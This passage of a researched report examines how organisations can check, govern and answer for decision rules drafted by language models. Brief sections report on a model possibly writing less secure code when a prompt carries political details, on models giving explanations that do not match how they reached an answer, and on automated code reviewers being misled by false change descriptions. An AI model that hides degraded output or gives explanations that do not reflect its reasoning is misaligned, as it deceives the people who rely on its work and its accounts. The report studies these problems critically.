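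Human programmers do not make mistakes independently either. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 people at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program without contacting one another, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding tools. They ran a million random inputs through 48 programs that had passed an initial test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

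The most common mistake was in checking whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. With a radius limit of 6, the faulty code wrongly reports that the points don't fit. The mistake appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust, and in programs from several coding tools. Even so, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and combining three programs by vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

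People and models make somewhat different mistakes. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written programs with thousands that people had submitted to a programming website years earlier. It simulated pairs of programs, counting a failure only when both programs in a pair failed. One of the three tasks was to decide whether one number divides the factorial of another. Among programs for this task that failed on average once in 100,000 cases, pairing two human-written programs cut failures by a factor of 212, pairing two model-written programs by 119, and pairing one of each by 407. If the programs' errors had been independent, the factor would have been 100,000.

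Mixed pairs of a person and a model usually did best, though neither people nor models did better on every task. An organisation can therefore have a person work out the expected answers for a rule that a model drafted, and have a model challenge a rule that a person drafted. It needs a record of who or what drafted each rule to plan these checks.

### Tendencies that no single rule reveals

A model may write worse code in some circumstances than in others. Each fault is visible in the code, but finding the pattern requires comparing many outputs and knowing which model and prompt produced each one.

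The best-known claim of this kind concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested the model on 50 coding tasks, with and without irrelevant details about who the code was for. Without such details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions accidentally taught it negative associations with certain names.

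The evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Each combination of details produced 250 programs, so the comparison is between 68 flawed programs and about 48. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the company tested 121 combinations, so a few such differences would be likely even if the details had no effect. The company reports several statistically significant effects but does not describe correcting for the number of combinations. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the company picked its most striking results. A language model also graded the programs, though it agreed fairly well with a human grader on a sample of 85.

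*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to repeat the finding using several versions of the experiment. In one version, the grader judged 85% of the programs insecure even without political details, which left little room for an increase. The post also says that the original report omits design details and that the team had no security background, so this is weak evidence against the claim.

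There is better evidence that the model has some political tendencies. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost never refused. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and another Chinese model, Qwen3, but that study tested the feature on political questions, not on code. Nobody has proven that such a tendency makes a model's code less secure, and nobody seems to have looked for a similar effect in benefit or insurance rules.

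Relevant context has a more ordinary influence, because a model can copy from it. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 writing code to read GIF images. With four sets of surrounding code, its programs passed every functional test but had a security hole that could be exploited with a zero-width image. The fifth set included a safety check from the reader for another image format. The model copied that check, and every program was secure. A model that drafts a new benefit rule from an agency's old ones could likewise copy their safeguards or their mistakes. A rule's origin therefore includes the material the model worked from as well as the model's name.

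### Asking the author why

Suppose an insurance policy requires customers to report damage "promptly", and a rule refuses claims made after 60 days. A reviewer asks why the limit is 60 days. A human drafter might reply that the claims office has always allowed 60 days, or admit that the number was a guess. The reviewer can then confirm the practice with the claims office or, if the number was a guess, knows that somebody still has to choose a limit.

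A model will also answer the question, but it produces its explanation in a separate computation that starts from the output already given, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever led to that output. The model could generate a plausible justification for "60 days" from the text of the rule alone.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing a detail in the prompt. If the model's decision changes, a faithful explanation should mention that detail. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of adding the word "secretly" to a story about a colleague, which flips the model's judgement of the colleague's motives. An unfaithful explanation would ignore the new word and still describe the colleague as generous.

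Results for recent models are mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether the changes that models propose to a text alter their own answers. Larger models did better, gaining about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. But *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found that when models judged whether two database records described the same thing, their own explanations were less faithful than those that separate software computed afterwards. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. These studies all concern explanations of single answers, so they leave open how well a model can explain a rule it drafted last year.

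Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers, as Soni and Kennedy recommend, is useful for a different reason, which is that it can bring up facts people can check. They asked GPT-4o about groundwater law in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, and it wrongly replied that a 2003 Act had never come into force. When they prompted it to check whether the Act had been repealed, it found the repeal. That was a single question, but a lawyer can look up the repeal whether or not the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

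For most rules, the drafter's reasons don't matter. If the policy itself sets a limit of 60 days, a reference to the clause justifies the number. The reasons matter when the source leaves the number open, because then the drafter made a choice. It is safer to have the model flag such choices while drafting than to ask for an explanation later.

The person who approved the rule may not know the reason either. In a study of programmers working with AI coding tools, *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), one participant wrote that "unrelated users can see nothing", but the code had no access check on the PDF files, so anyone could open them. Participants understood their code better with Aporia, which prompts them to make the design decisions themselves, than with an ordinary coding assistant.

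### Human authors forget too

These objections depend on a human author being available and honest. But drafters retire, and few people remember why they chose a number ten years ago. Drafters may also give false accounts, as a senior official did in the Robodebt case.

A good written record can replace some of what people forget. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) divides the reasons for a program change into 15 components, including its goal, the need for it and the alternatives, and uses several kinds of project record to recover them. An organisation can't record everything a person thought while drafting a rule, but it can keep everything that passed between it and a model. The rule engine that Handschuh and colleagues use stores each model answer with its date and messages.

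With such a record, a reviewer can also delete one sentence from the source text, run the stored prompt again several times, and see whether the limit is still 60 days. This experiment would be impossible with a person, and it works only if the supplier still offers the same model. For a recent rule, the reviewer may learn more from the experiment than from the model's own explanation.

Stigma is another reason for caution about origin. If a "model-written" label means three extra weeks of review, drafters have an incentive to leave it off, particularly when they have edited the text themselves. The label could also distort the review. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which eight models reviewed code for security flaws. Notes about the code's author or earlier checks changed how readily the models flagged code, but not how well they told flawed code from sound code. In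 another experiment, misleading descriptions of code changes caused automated reviewers to miss 32 of 33 real flaws. A third experiment found no significant effect from misleading comments, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

An organisation can reduce both risks by asking the same questions about the origin of every rule, whether a person or a model wrote it. The manager who plans the review needs the answers, but the reviewer can work without them, as the participants did in the 2023 blind comparison of human and model drafts.

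### When an organisation needs to know the author

Knowing who or what wrote a rule helps an organisation decide how thoroughly to check it before use. If the organisation has good error figures for a particular model, prompt and type of text, it can use them to decide how many cases to test and who should work out the answers. Without such figures, it has to assume a high error rate.

When someone finds a fault in a rule, a record of what wrote it lets people recall other rules from the same source for review. Suppose an insurer with 1,200 rules discovers that a model translated "within 60 days" as "fewer than 60 days", so the rule refused people who claimed on the last day. If the insurer's records show which rules came from that model and prompt, it might have 40 to re-examine first. Otherwise it has to search all 1,200. Other insurers that used the same model also need to be warned about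 the fault. The records should include dates because a model can change while keeping the same name.

Origin also helps to establish who was responsible for a fault, since a supplier, a drafter and an adopter may each have contributed.

A reader can work out what a rule does in a given case, tell an applicant which condition they failed, or correct a known mistake without knowing who or what wrote the rule. Whether the rule matches its source text also depends only on the two texts. A wrongly refused applicant has the same argument against the rule regardless of its author.

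## Who answers for a decision made by a model-written rule?

Suppose a customer reports a burst pipe on day 60, and the insurer refuses her claim because its model turned "within 60 days" into "fewer than 60 days". At least six parties contributed to that refusal, and each can blame someone else.

| Party | Contribution | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trained the model that wrote "fewer than" | Its terms told users to check the output |
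| Tool vendor | Built the drafting tool and its automatic checks | The insurer chose the source text and the test cases |
| Drafter | Gave the model the clause and the prompt | Catching mistakes was the reviewer's job |
| Reviewer | Passed the rule | Every test succeeded, and none had a claim on day 60 |
| Adopter | Approved the rule for use | The reviewer and the vendor had both vouched for it |
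| Operator | Ran the engine and sent the refusal | Claims staff cannot change rules |

All six could be telling the truth. Philosophers call this the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, nobody's share looks large enough to justify blaming them. The blame may then fall on whoever is nearest to the result, such as the claims handler who signed the letter.

The insurer owes the customer the money whoever made the mistake, because her contract is with the insurer. The insurer can then try to recover its loss from the vendor, if their contract allows it. It is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares, and ordered the airline to pay. For a public benefit, the agency with the legal power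 to decide is responsible in the same way, as the Australian government was for Robodebt.

Within the organisation, the adopter is the most responsible for a rule's decisions, because the adopter could have rejected the rule. This assumes that the adopter had the time and knowledge to judge it. A manager who signs off 1,200 rules in an afternoon has approved them in name only, and the responsibility then lies largely with whoever designed the process that way.

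### Accountability without a human author

Rule engines have a good reputation for accountability. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, rates four kinds of system on six items of evidence about a decision: the facts available at the time, the logic, the thresholds, indicators of the decision's quality, any override, and a timeline that nobody can alter unnoticed. A system gets credit for an item only if it produces that evidence without extra tools or logging.

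| Kind of system | Items with full credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Machine learning with a human reviewer | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| A team of AI agents that delegate tasks | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

The rule engine loses a point only because a tamper-evident timeline needs special logging. But Solozobov describes the engine's rules as "human-authored" and argues that responsibility stays contained because an investigator can identify who wrote and who deployed each rule.

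The score does not change if a model wrote the rules, because none of the six items concerns authorship. An investigator can still read the 60-day rule and see which facts it used. Someone switched the rule on, so the deployment can still be traced to a person. But no person chose the words "fewer than", so an investigator tracing that wording will find a prompt, a model version and an employee who accepted the draft.

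The scale rates only decisions. If it also covered how rules are written, PolicyEngine's arrangement, in which several agents divide the work of writing a rule, would resemble the bottom row of the table. An organisation could therefore have nearly complete evidence of how a rule decided a case but very little of how the rule came to be worded as it is.

Solozobov also separates evidence that a process took place from evidence that it was good enough. A signed approval form shows only that the approval took place. To judge whether the approval meant anything, an investigator would need to know which cases the reviewer tried and what the reviewer compared them with.

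The scores come from one independent researcher, who designed the scale and applied it without testing it on working systems. The ranking stays the same if partial evidence earns half a point, which gives scores of 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17. Giving rule engines full credit for indicators of quality looks too generous, though. They get it because their results are an exact pass or fail, but an unfaithful rule also gives exact results. Solozobov accepts that the score measures what evidence a design supplies at the outset, not how well an organisation governs its decisions.

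### Is the software an "AI system" under EU law?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies and agencies that provide or use "AI systems", so the definition of that term determines whether a rule engine falls under the Act. An AI system must have some autonomy and must infer from its input "how to generate outputs" such as decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This clearly describes a benefit calculator that programmers wrote by hand, but it is much less clear whether it describes one that a model drafted and an official approved.

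The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are the main official interpretation, though they are not binding. They divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and an element of the definition does not have to be present in both. They exclude "basic data processing", meaning software that follows fixed, human-programmed rules without learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle".

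On this wording, there is a good case that the Act covers an engine whose rules a model wrote. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, and recital 12 mentions the ability to derive "models or algorithms" from inputs or data. A rule that a model drafts from a statute is an algorithm derived from an input. A decision tree that a machine-learning program builds from 10,000 old loan files is as fixed and readable as any model-written rule, yet it would normally fall within the definition because a learning technique produced it. It is hard to see why a tree that a language model derives from a statute should be treated differently.

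One possible reason is that the language model is a separate product. Training produced the loan tree itself, whereas the language model only wrote text that somebody later put into an engine. If drafting with a model were enough to make software an AI system, a payroll spreadsheet with formulas from a chatbot would be one, and few people would expect that from a law that aims to exclude simple software.

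On the opposite view, only the running program matters. The program compares an income with a limit and infers nothing, so it resembles the "simpler traditional software" that recital 12 contrasts with AI. But the Commission also counts some hand-written rule systems as AI, including expert systems, which apply rules encoded by specialists, and engines that reach conclusions by deduction. The Aethis engine uses a solver, and the 1986 program for the British Nationality Act used logical deduction, so either could count as AI even if people had written every rule.

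Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, pointed out this contradiction in the draft guidelines of February 2025. Recital 12 excludes rules that people define but includes expert systems, whose rules people define. It suggested that the Commission was probably really separating basic rules from complex ones. The final guidelines, published in July 2025, kept both passages.

A person's approval might also take the rule outside the Act. Recital 12 refers to rules that people "defined", and a minister who signs a regulation has defined its rules even if civil servants wrote every word. This argument is convincing when a reviewer has worked through the source text and corrected the draft, but weak when someone has only clicked "approve". The word "solely" also counts against it, and a bank could use the same argument to take its machine-learned decision tree for loans outside the Act.

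Treating such software as covered fits the guidelines best, because they exclude a system only if no AI technique played a part at any stage. But the Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Mixed designs are easier to classify. If a language model reads the applicant's documents while the system is running, the system as a whole infers from its input, regardless of who wrote the rules.

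The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the point. The nearest cases come from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria, and none of them involves rules that a model wrote. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a phone company's claim against a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees gave him rights under the AI Act, and in November 2024 the Bulgarian court referred 17 questions to the Court of Justice. Phone billing would be a good test of the Act's definition of an AI system because it is largely arithmetic. The CJEU's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Court rejected a second request involving the same parties, finding it manifestly inadmissible for lack of information. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk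 AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) reports a further Bulgarian case, which asks whether software that simulates a road accident from data entered by an expert is a "high-risk AI system".

### Which uses are high-risk?

Classifying software as an AI system has few legal consequences by itself. The heavy duties, such as risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight, apply only to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published for comment in May, classify many example uses as high-risk or not.

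| Use of an AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Deciding who qualifies for unemployment benefit or social housing | Yes |
| Deciding on a tax remission | Not as a public benefit |
| Scoring a person for a mortgage or consumer loan | Yes |
| Detecting forged documents in loan applications | Not as credit scoring |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Assessing a company's claim for reimbursement of costs | Not as a public benefit |

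The burst-pipe rule would not be high-risk under the insurance heading, which covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Rules that block payments on suspicion of money laundering are outside the credit heading, unless the same system also assesses creditworthiness.

If the running program turned out not to be an AI system, regulators might still look at the tool that drafted its rules. That tool assesses no applicants, but one of the Commission's recruitment examples suggests it could still be high-risk. The Commission would exempt an AI system that turns a recruiter's list of required qualifications into a job description. It would class the system as high-risk if the system generated the qualifications itself from a general description of the post, because it would then influence who can get the job. A model that copies a statutory income limit into code resembles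 the exempt system, while one that fills a gap in the text, for instance by turning "promptly" into 60 days, is closer to the high-risk one. This is only an analogy from a non-binding draft about recruitment, but it sensibly focuses on who chose the criteria.

The Act also limits how far parties can shift these duties to one another. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", normally whoever develops the system or markets it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an organisation may take on those duties if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. An agency that adapts a general chatbot to decide benefit claims therefore cannot assume that the chatbot's maker will answer for it. The maker, in turn, cannot rely on terms that forbid high-risk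 uses if its marketing promotes them.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for benefits, credit and the other listed uses as 2 December 2027. Systems already in use are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the Commission's draft, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

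If an organisation cannot tell whether its engine is an AI system, Data Protection Report recommends first asking whether the use is on the high-risk list. If it is not, the organisation will rarely need to argue at length about whether the engine makes inferences. An agency that decides benefit claims should plan on being covered. Documentation and logs would help it answer complaints even if a court later took the narrower view of what counts as an AI system.

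### Rules in banks and insurance companies

Banks have their own regime, which regulators call model risk management, for software that can make expensive mistakes. "Model" here means a calculation or method, such as a formula for estimating loan defaults, not necessarily a language model.

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the main 2011 guidance. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. It excludes "deterministic rule-based processes and software" with no such theory behind their design or use. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which it calls novel and rapidly evolving.

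The two exclusions together leave out most model-written rules, because the finished rule is deterministic software and the model that drafted it is generative AI. The agencies expect banks to apply suitable controls to excluded tools but don't specify any. The guidance is also voluntary, in that a bank faces no supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI. That request was still being planned on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

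Some fixed rules probably still fall under the US definition of a model. Suppose a bank refuses loans when repayments would exceed 40% of income. If the bank's lawyers copied the 40% from a regulation, the rule is plain software. If analysts chose it because defaults rise sharply above that level, the rule rests on statistical theory and may be part of a model. If a language model supplied the number and nobody asked where it came from, the bank can't tell which case applies.

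Canada, by contrast, has broadened its definition of a model. *Guideline E-23*, issued by OSFI, which supervises the country's banks and federally regulated insurers, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It defines a model as an application of "theoretical, empirical, judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques" that processes input data to generate results. The law firm DWW points out that the previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. When companies complained that the new definition was too broad, OSFI replied that it was "intentionally broad".

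OSFI, Canada's federal financial regulator, could well treat a fixed rule for flagging suspicious insurance claims as a model, because the rule rests on somebody's judgement about what looks suspicious. A rule that only repeats a limit from the policy is less likely to count as one. OSFI does not mention rule engines by name. It lets institutions exempt models with negligible risk from most requirements, so whether a rule counts as a model matters less than how much harm it could do.

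The Canadian guideline is also more useful for assigning responsibility. It distinguishes the model's owner, developer, reviewer, approver and user, who are roughly the people inside the insurer in the burst-pipe case, and it requires the review to be independent of development. The institution remains accountable for its use of models, so an insurer subject to these rules could not answer a regulator by blaming its supplier. OSFI declined to make allowances for vendors that refuse to share documentation, and told institutions that they were responsible for obtaining enough. If a vendor's product contains another company's AI model, the institution must also decide whether it can accept that risk.

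### What the affected person can demand

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It applies to both learned models and fixed rules, so it covers an engine that refuses someone a benefit without human involvement, whether or not the engine is an AI system and whoever wrote its rules.

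Such decisions are lawful only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and have a human step in. The adopter's approval of the rule is no substitute for these rights, because the adopter looked at the rule months earlier and knew nothing about this applicant.

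An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign the result. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* summarises the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA case, in which a German credit agency, SCHUFA, calculated the probability that people would repay, and banks decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly on" it. A vendor that runs an eligibility engine for an insurer could be in the same position as SCHUFA if the insurer nearly always follows the engine's recommendation. Both companies would then have to answer to the customer under data protection law.

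The limits of "similarly significant" are still in dispute. In an Austrian case, a consumer association is suing an online shop that automatically withholds payment options such as instalments from customers with poor credit ratings. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that the Court of Justice must decide whether this counts as an automated decision.

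People can also ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data were used in the assessment and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must submit them to a court or regulator, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

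A rule engine can meet this standard more easily than most software. The insurer can tell its customer that she reported the damage on day 60, that the rule accepts reports up to day 59, and that reporting one day earlier would have changed the result. She can check this against her policy and see the mistake. If the insurer says only that she reported "too late", she cannot tell that the rule is wrong. A useful explanation therefore includes the policy clause the rule is meant to apply as well as the condition she failed.

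### Who pays for harm?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) also does not depend on what counts as AI, because it treats all software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

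Suppose a company sells hospitals software that calculates drug doses. A language model drafted its rules and left out the exception for patients with kidney disease, and a patient suffers an overdose. The company is liable for the defective product, even if it shows that a model wrote the rule or that its reviewers worked carefully. If the company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or causal link is likely.

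The patient might also be able to sue the model provider, but this is much less certain. The language model is software and therefore a product, but it is not part of the program that calculated the dose. The directive's preamble excludes mere source code, so the provider could argue that the text of a rule is not a product. The patient would have to show that a model is defective because it sometimes writes a wrong rule, even though the provider will have warned customers that it does.

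Most people harmed by a faulty rule will get nothing from the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A family that loses its housing benefit for a year has to appeal or bring a claim against the agency, and the burst-pipe customer has to rely on her insurance contract. A separate EU proposal would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

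### The Post Office and its computer evidence

All these routes depend on someone being able to prove that the software was wrong. In Britain, hundreds of sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran post office branches, could not. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu had developed without any language model. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster. Many paid out of their savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and related offences in cases that relied on Horizon data.

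One of Horizon's faults came to light in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015. A branch operator entered a cash transfer of £8,000 and pressed the key again when the screen did not respond. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving the branch with an apparent shortfall of £24,000. The fault appeared only in particular circumstances, so most branches never saw it and most of Horizon's accounts were right. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that the early version had not been "remotely robust".

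Such faults were harder to expose because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. From 1984, Parliament required prosecutors to show that a computer was operating properly before they could use its records. It repealed that requirement in a 1999 Act, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. Defendants then had to produce some evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records.

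Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for Horizon data before her trial but did not get what she needed. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of overturning most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, and Scotland passed its own law.

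The presumption could mislead a court even more easily when the engine works correctly but the rule it runs is unfaithful. In the burst-pipe case, an expert could truthfully testify that the engine worked correctly on day 60, and the refusal would still be wrong. The customer has one advantage over the sub-postmasters, because her whole case depends on one line that a judge can read if the insurer discloses it.

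The UK government has accepted that the presumption should be reviewed. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice collected views on how criminal courts should treat evidence generated by software. It proposed to concentrate on complex systems like Horizon and leave out routine digital material such as text messages and photographs. The consultation did not change the law. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists had already suggested requiring whoever relies on computer evidence to disclose the system's known faults and how its operators manage errors and changes. For a model-written rule, the equivalent disclosure would include the text of the rule in force on the day, its source clause and any faults the organisation had already found in it.

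## How can model-written rules be checked before they are used?

If someone had tested the insurer's rule on a claim from day 60, the burst-pipe customer would not have needed a lawyer. Testing cases is one of several ways to check a rule before adopting it. Each method compares the rule with something else, such as the other rules, an expert's answers or an older program, and finds only the faults that the comparison reveals.

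### Checking rules against each other

Static checks examine rules without running them on any cases. Suppose an engine goes down this list and stops at the first rule that fits:

1. A claim below 500 francs needs no receipt.
2. A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt.
3. A claim above 2,000 francs needs a receipt and a manager's signature.

The list has two faults. No rule covers a claim for exactly 500 francs, and rule 3 never applies, because rule 2 fits every claim above 2,000 francs first. Write c1, c2 and c3 for the three conditions. A solver can find both faults by looking for amounts that satisfy these formulas:

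`Gap: not (c1 or c2 or c3)`

`Rule 3 can apply: c3 and not (c1 or c2)`

For the first formula, the solver returns 500. For the second, it proves that no amount satisfies it, so rule 3 is unreachable. In an engine that applies every matching rule, the solver can also find contradictions by searching for a case that satisfies the conditions of two rules with opposite results.

Handschuh and colleagues at the University of St. Gallen compared static checks with reviews by language models. They planted one fault in each set of rules, program or prompt. The static checks found every structural fault in the rules, whatever the size of the set, without calling a model. The models almost always found contradictions and references to unknown facts. But at 64 rules, models that reviewed code or prompts found an unreachable rule in only two or three of ten cases. The models found a missing rule in three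 of ten reviews of rules and in none of the reviews of code or prompts.

Ten artefacts are too few for precise rates, but the gap is large and easy to explain. A reader has to compare a rule with every earlier rule to see that it is unreachable, and 64 rules form 2,016 pairs. A missing rule is hard to notice because there is no text to check.

Static checks take little effort once the rules are in a language that supports them, but they don't compare the rules with the source text. The burst-pipe rule would pass with "fewer than 60 days" because that wording contradicts nothing and leaves no gap if the next rule refuses everyone else. The checks can also flag a gap that the drafter left on purpose, for instance to send unusual claims to a person.

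### Using the checker's messages to repair a draft

A failed check is more useful if the model can act on it. Handschuh and colleagues ran their drafting loop five times on a one-sentence policy, with six test cases that the model never saw. Three runs produced a rule that passed all six on the first attempt, and the other two did so after the model corrected the same syntax error.

The model repaired faulty drafts more often when the error message named the fix. With the message "expected ';'", it repaired a faulty draft at the first request in five of ten runs. When the message explained that semicolons, not commas, separate the items in that position, it succeeded in all ten. In a larger test with 36 drafts for 12 policies, such messages raised the number of successful repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

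The clearer error message mainly reduces the number of attempts the model needs to write a well-formed rule. Software would have rejected the bad syntax anyway, and a well-formed rule can still misstate the policy. If feedback on a failed test describes the test case, the model can patch the rule for that case alone, so the team should keep another set of cases for a single final test.

### Test cases from an expert

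Test cases bring in the source text, provided that somebody works out the expected results from it. Random cases often miss a fault. The faulty spacecraft rule, for example, gave the wrong result for two of 16 combinations of facts. If all 16 are equally likely, one random case misses the fault with probability 7/8, and ten random cases all miss it with probability:

`(7/8)^10 ≈ 0.26`

It takes 23 random cases to bring this below 5%. If the fault affects only one applicant in 1,000, it takes about 3,000.

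An expert who chooses cases to test each condition needs only five. The correct rule is `A or (B and not C) or D`, where A is the normal requirement, B an exemption for older pilots, C the circumstance that cancels it, and D a separate exemption for veterans. For each condition, the expert looks for two cases that differ only in that condition and have different results. Aviation engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage. Five cases are enough because one case can belong to several pairs.

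| Case | A | B | C | D | Result under the statute | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | accept | accept |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | accept | accept |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | accept | **refuse** |

Case 5 exposes the fault. But suppose the drafter chooses the cases by looking at the faulty draft, `A or (B and not C) or (B and D)`. There, D matters only for older pilots who have lost their exemption, so the drafter replaces case 5 with one where B, C and D are all true. Both the statute and the faulty rule accept that applicant. All five tests now pass and miss the fault, even though every expected result is correct and every condition in the draft has a test.

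Somebody other than the drafter should write the tests, working from the source text without seeing the draft. Handschuh and colleagues list "Circular Evaluation", in which the test answers come from the model or developer under test, among five designs that look sound but are not. They advise finalising the cases and answers before the first model call. Simpson and colleagues partly separated testing from drafting. An immigration solicitor with more than 20 years' experience wrote the scenarios for their two nationality areas, but she also validated the formalised rules, so any misreading of hers could have ended up in both the rules and the tests.

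The number of targeted cases grows with the number of conditions, not combinations. A rule with 30 conditions usually needs only about 31, which is about five hours' work if an expert spends ten minutes on each. Each numerical limit also needs cases just below, at and just above it, such as days 59, 60 and 61 for the burst-pipe rule. Even a thorough set will miss an exception that the expert has overlooked.

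### Comparing a new rule with the program it replaces

When an organisation replaces old software, the old program can supply the expected result for any input. A solver then doesn't need a list of cases. It searches the whole permitted range for an input x on which the two programs differ:

`old(x) ≠ new(x)`

If the search finds an input on which the programs differ, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the programs are equivalent over the range searched. Vernie and Grabmair used the same kind of search to compare drafts with one another.

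*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) applies the method to programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 that still runs core systems in banks and governments. Its tool translates COBOL into Python and checks the result. One example is a tax calculation that charges 24% on incomes up to and including $191,950 and 32% above that. Blain wrote a faulty translation by hand that charges 24% only on incomes below $191,950. Tests at $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000 all pass, but the solver returns an income of exactly $191,950, on which the original program charges $46,068 and the translation charges $61,424.

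In April 2026, Blain had Claude Opus 4.7 translate 586 COBOL programs and checked each translation in this way.

| Origin of the COBOL program | Programs | Proved equivalent | Confirmed errors | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent authors, main sample | 94 | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Generated by software for the test | 440 | 440 | 0 | 0 |
| Others, nearly all hand-written by Blain | 52 | 40 | 8 | 4 |
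| Total | 586 | 520 | 38 | 28 |

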